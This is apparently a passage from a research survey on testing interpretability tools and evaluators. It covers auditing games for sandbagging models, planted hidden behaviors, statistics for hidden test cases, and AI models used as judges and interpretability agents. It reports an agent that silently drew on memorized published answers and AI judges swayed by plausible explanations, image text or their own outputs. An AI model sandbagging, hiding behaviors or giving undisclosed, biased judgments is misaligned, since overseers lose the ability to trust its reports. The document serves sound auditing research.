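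False alarms can be common. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a blinded team wrongly flagged all three harmless models in the final round's first phase. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on an ordinary model with no planted behavior. The auditor correctly concluded that nothing was hidden 8% of the time under one prompt, and 49% and 53% of the time under two others.

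Liu and Yang mixed eight clean models with 24 flawed ones and didn't mention planted flaws to the auditor. The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, but it also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of these failures were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A script written for the task found all 24 flaws, though the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for.

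### Comparing tools with simply questioning the model

A successful audit doesn't show that the interpretability tool was responsible, because the auditor might have learned as much by asking the model how it makes decisions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to separate the tool's contribution from what the auditor could learn by asking.

They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a randomly generated rule that used one to four of the ten facts it received. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third learned no explanation. An AI evaluator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one further source of information, and wrote down the rule it thought the model was using. A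 second AI model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of the model's decisions this predicted correctly:

| Extra information | No explanation learned | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
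| Sparse-autoencoder units | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Each figure is uncertain by about two points either way. When models explained themselves truthfully, their explanations were at least as useful as any tool. When they didn't, the two gradient methods helped by about three to five points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

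In the first row, ten examples alone were enough for about 75% accuracy. A study that reported only the 74.9% for sparse autoencoders would make them look informative, although the evaluator did just as well without them. The best tool's advantage depended on the rule's difficulty. With four relevant facts, accuracy was only about 57% to 61% for every method.

Prediction accuracy can understate a tool's contribution. Relevance patching helped the evaluator much more with naming the relevant facts than with making predictions, because the evaluator still had to work out the exact thresholds. The test was limited to a small model and tables of labeled facts, and its ten examples were random, whereas a real auditor would choose informative questions. Its results for gradients don't carry over directly to heatmaps that people judge by eye, but Colin and colleagues made the same kind of comparison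 for heatmaps by including people who saw only the network's answers.

### Whether planted properties resemble natural ones

Researchers often plant a behavior by giving a finished language model extra training on that behavior alone. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that, in 33 models, comparing internal activity before and after this training revealed its subject, even when the models were processing seemingly unrelated text. A tool may therefore do well on such models but fail on a behavior that emerged gradually from varied data.

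Szablewski and colleagues tested how the method used to plant a quirk in a model affects how easily tools can detect it. They used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Ease of detection still varied greatly. The quirk was often harder to detect when the researchers mixed the relevant examples into the model's original training process, and usually much harder when a new model learned it by imitating another model's answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar spread, with their investigator's average success rate ranging from 51.3% on the models that were easiest to audit to 22.2% on the hardest.

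Failure on planted properties is therefore more informative than success. A tool that can't find an artificially obvious behavior is unlikely to find a subtle one. There are exceptions, because a developer who deliberately hides a behavior may make it harder to find than one that arose by accident. It also helps to confirm that the model with the planted behavior reliably shows it and has kept its general abilities, as *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends.

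The shortcuts in the X-ray networks are probably closer to natural ones, because the networks learned them from misleading training data, as networks do with real shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network that was supposed to detect hip fractures but relied on which scanner had taken the image. Even so, a tag on every image from one age group is a stronger and more consistent cue than most real data would contain.

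### How many hidden cases to use

Suppose a team gives its evaluators 30 hidden cases with false claims, and they accept none. Their true error rate could still be well above zero. If they accept a false claim with probability $p$, the chance of no mistakes in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 cases this is 9.5%. The bound falls slowly as the number of cases grows:

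| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single mistake in 30 would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 15%. The team also needs a separate set of true claims to measure how often evaluators wrongly reject true claims.

The upper bound on the false-match rate depends on whether "can't tell" answers are counted. Houston's examiners made no false matches in 143 comparisons of bullets or cartridge cases from different guns, which gives an upper bound of 2.1%. Counting only the 37 definite answers raises it to 7.8%. Both bounds are too low, because the comparisons came from at most 51 cases, and those within a case often involved the same guns and the same two examiners.

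Repeated tests of the same model also may not be independent. In Liu and Yang's study, the three audits of each flawed model always agreed, so the 72 audits provided no more information than 24 would have. Liu and Yang allowed for this and gave a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. Treating the audits as independent would have narrowed the interval to 88% to 99%.

For explanation images, a team could train one classifier on photographs in which every cat has a small watermark, and another on photographs in which the watermark appears equally often on every animal. The team would check that adding the watermark to a picture of a dog changes the first classifier's answer to "cat" and doesn't change the second's. Evaluators would then receive heatmaps from both, mixed in with their ordinary work, each with the claim that its classifier relies on the watermark. The claim is true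 of the first classifier and false of the second, and evaluators can't tell which is which from the photographs alone. To get 30 independent cases, the team would have to vary the planted cue and train new classifiers, since 30 heatmaps from one classifier would mostly repeat the same test.

That takes time, and so does hiding the cases. At Houston's rate of one case a month, 30 would take two and a half years. A small team could run a larger announced test first, then use a few hidden cases to look for signs that evaluators do worse when they don't know they are being tested.

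## Using AI models as evaluators

People are too slow to check every unit in a large network, so researchers increasingly use AI models instead. Some models label a unit from its images or rate an explanation, much as a study participant would. Others work as agents that run a whole study, choosing the experiments, interpreting the results and writing the explanation.

### Scoring a label by its predictions

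AI ratings of explanation images can have the same weakness as human ratings. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) to score heatmaps from 0 to 5, with 5 for maps that cover the whole object and nothing else. If an image model wrongly answered "dog" because of a leash, a faithful heatmap would mark the leash and get a low score.

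It is better to score a label by what it predicts. As in Heap and colleagues' scoring of text descriptions, one step produces the label and the next tests it. For images, a model sees only the label and some new photographs, and predicts how strongly each will activate the unit. A program then calculates the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Here is an invented example on a scale from 0 to 10:

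| New photograph | Real activation | Predicted from "dog heads" | Predicted from "long fur" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle's face | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Long-haired dog from behind | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Shaggy rug | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Cat's face | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beach | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Dog heads" scores 0.64 and "long fur" scores 0.92. But with only the photographs of the poodle, the truck and the beach, both labels would have scored above 0.99. The test therefore needs photographs that fit one rival label but not another.

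A persuasive picture can't raise this score unless the label also predicts what the unit does. But a high score doesn't show that the network learned anything interesting, since Heap and colleagues got high scores from random networks. A low score may also result from errors in the predicting model, such as failing to detect the fur in a photograph.

### An agent that repeats published studies

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 could work out what each part does in language model circuits. The agent received a list of the parts and 20 example prompts. Most of the parts were attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

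The agent could check which words a head attended to and which next words its output made more likely. It could also replace a head's output with the output from a different sentence and see how the model's prediction changed. After each round of experiments, it wrote several hypotheses and designed new tests. It averaged 4.5 rounds per part. Claude then grouped the parts that seemed to do the same job. In a simpler "one-shot" system used for comparison, Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and had to give an explanation straight away.

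The researchers compared the results with explanations that people had already published. They used six studies, by teams led by Wang, Tigges, Hanna, García-Carrasco, Merullo and Prakash:

| Team | What the language model has to do | Language model | Parts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Work out that John gave the drink to Mary | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| Tigges | The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
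| Hanna | Give a war an end year later than its start year | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
| García-Carrasco | Complete a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
| Merullo | Name the color of an object described earlier | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 |
| Prakash | Say which object is in a particular box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

For each of Claude's explanations, GPT-5 chose the published explanation that matched it best. Both systems came fairly close to the published analyses but usually didn't match them perfectly. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, despite running its own experiments.

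### Problems with treating human explanations as correct

Some of the mismatches may have been the human researchers' mistakes. Tigges's team had described one head as attending to the previous word, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text and found that the previous word (or word fragment) got the most attention in only 42% of them. The published label could still fairly describe the head's role in the original task, but a judge that treats it as the only right answer penalizes an agent for reporting the exceptions. Haklay's team also found doubtful cases among 40 heads that had been grouped together in Prakash's study, which several of them had co-written.

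Comparing final answers also gives no credit for good research. The agent tested whether a head that picks out the recipient of a gift would still work if the giver was a company. The one-shot system couldn't test anything, but it could get the same score by arriving at the same description.

The most serious problem was that Claude could already recall some of the answers. When the researchers asked it, without providing any data, to describe the circuit for the task about Mary and John, it put at least 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. This would have been easy to miss, because during the study Claude hadn't mentioned recognizing the task, it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and its explanations still contained errors. For the task about boxes, Claude said it didn't know the study but guessed a mechanism much like the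 published one.

To find out how much Claude relied on the data, the team mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy on the task about Mary and John fell substantially once scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mix, so Claude wasn't simply reciting an answer from memory. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or found the pattern despite the noise.

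Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the language model's predictions. The researchers swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that determine what it passes on (OV). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is then

$$\operatorname{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

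where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the predictions changed. If $a$ is a head's average distance from the rest of its group and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other group, its silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. For example, a head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$ scores 0.5.

Across five of the tasks, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human researchers' groups between 0.02 and 0.21. The test therefore distinguishes the agent's and researchers' groups from random ones, although even the human groups weren't sharply separated from one another. It checks only the grouping, so a correct group with the wrong label would still score well.

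### Biases in general judging

Irrelevant information affects AI judges even though they have no career or reputation that depends on a result. Most of the evidence comes from general tasks, such as judging answers to questions about photographs.

In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had eight models score how well generated images followed instructions. Filters that made people more attractive raised the average score for four judges and lowered it for the other four. Other changes had larger effects. Drawing boxes around the main objects raised GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05, although boxes sometimes lowered other judges' scores. Printing the instruction on the image raised average scores for every judge and type of scene. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes barely reduced the effects. In a later study of six models, *Don't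 Look at the Numbers* (2026), numbers written on an image shifted quality ratings 2.5 times as much as severe damage to the image did.

The order in which an AI judge sees two options can change which one it prefers. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI judge preferred a human-edited video to an AI-edited one 55.6% of the time when the human's came first, but only 20.2% when it came second. Repeated runs of Gemini 3 Pro in the same order agreed 83% to 87% of the time. Someone who repeated the test in only one order could easily have mistaken this consistency for accuracy.

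**Supplied labels and explanations.** *When Prompts Mislead* (2026) describes a model that looked for signs of disease in images of the retina. When given no description of any finding, it detected 82% of cases of drusen, a kind of deposit. A neutral description of drusen raised this to 90%, while a description of a different finding lowered it to 72%. Neither description suggested what was in the image.

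*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown alone, but 29.7% when the same answers came with a plausible explanation. They also rejected fewer correct answers with explanations (12.6%) than without (23.3%). The explanations made the judges more lenient, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, rejecting more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

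Evidence conflicts on whether models favor their own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers written by all eight, and on average a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favored their own output, nine disfavored it and three did neither. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text. For image captions, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model tested, and signs that models may also favor others from the same family. An easy precaution is to have each label judged by a model from a different family than the one that wrote it.

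### Evidence about explanation images

None of these experiments tested saliency maps or feature visualizations. The closest is another test by Cai and colleagues, in which 12 models judged answers about objects in photographs. The models rejected 73.0% of wrong answers shown alone and 57.5% of those with an explanation. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the models rejected 50.3%. The box marked the object's location correctly, but the object was the wrong answer. Similarly, a heatmap may correctly mark a cat's ears even though the network doesn't use them. Such heatmaps would probably mislead AI judges sometimes too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

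Researchers often check an AI judge by comparing it with people. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues found correlations above 0.60 between their judge and three researchers on six of nine measures of explanation quality. In the blinded study by Zhou and colleagues, both AI raters preferred the same method as the human raters. Such agreement is useful for predicting what people will find clear, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because people and AI models may find the same image plausible.

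AI models and people may also agree for different reasons. According to *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), AI models' overall ratings of images matched people's well, but individual image features affected the two sets of ratings differently. The models also did poorly on judgments that people find easy, such as whether a body has the right anatomy.

Some AI judges hardly use the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had models choose the better of two answers about a picture. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people's choices 66.5% of the time with the picture and 65.5% without it. The models tended to choose the more informative answer, even when it was wrong. Images helped most of the newer judges that Cai and colleagues tested, so how much a judge uses the image may depend on the model and the task. A researcher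 can check by running the judge again with a blank image; if its ratings hardly change, they are based on the text.

### Why ten AI judges aren't ten independent opinions

Running a model many times is cheap, and it shows how much the answers vary. But if the model has a bias, the runs will probably share it. The number of independent judges that a panel of $n$ is worth depends on the average correlation $\rho$ between the judges' errors:

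$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Adding more judges like these could not raise that number above $1/0.36$, or about 2.8. Judges from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, which limits a panel of such judges to the equivalent of about 1.9 independent ones.

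Using different models as evaluators helps, but they still often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Repeated runs of one model share the same training, so their errors are probably even more correlated.

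These figures come from text judging, and the correlations could be higher or lower for explanation images. Either way, unanimous agreement among copies of one model isn't blind verification by several evaluators, because an image that fools one copy is likely to fool the others. As with people, giving the verifier different evidence helps more than adding verifiers.

### Adapting the safeguards to AI evaluators

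Some safeguards are easier to apply to an AI model than to a person. A researcher can start a new session for each evaluation and leave out the label, the author's name and the hoped-for result, which a person might learn from a colleague. The researcher should also remove any text printed on the image. When the judge compares two items, it should see them in each order equally often. In the video test, averaging the two orders would have given the human editors a win rate of 37.9%, but the large difference between orders would still be a reason to distrust the judge.

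The staged procedure, in which evaluators make predictions before they see the explanation image, also applies to AI models. Cai and colleagues tested a related precaution by telling judges to answer each question themselves before assessing the supplied answer. This raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13% compared with showing them the explanations without that instruction. Telling judges to be conservative raised it by 25%, but one model did slightly worse. Withholding the explanation during the first stage is safer than telling judges to resist it.

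An AI agent asked to repeat a published study may have learned the result in training, and that knowledge is harder to hide. Researchers can ask the agent beforehand what it knows about the result, though an agent that denies knowing it may still guess well. They can also test the agent on a newly trained network with a planted property, which has no published answer to remember.

Decoys, hidden test cases and trials with false labels also work for AI evaluators, and can be run on samples too large to be practical with people. The results apply only to the model and instructions tested. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), four AI judges compared the same pairs of human and AI critiques, and preferred the AI critique in anywhere from 51.3% of pairs (Claude Opus 5) to 88.7% (GPT-4o). A team that switches models therefore needs to measure error rates again.
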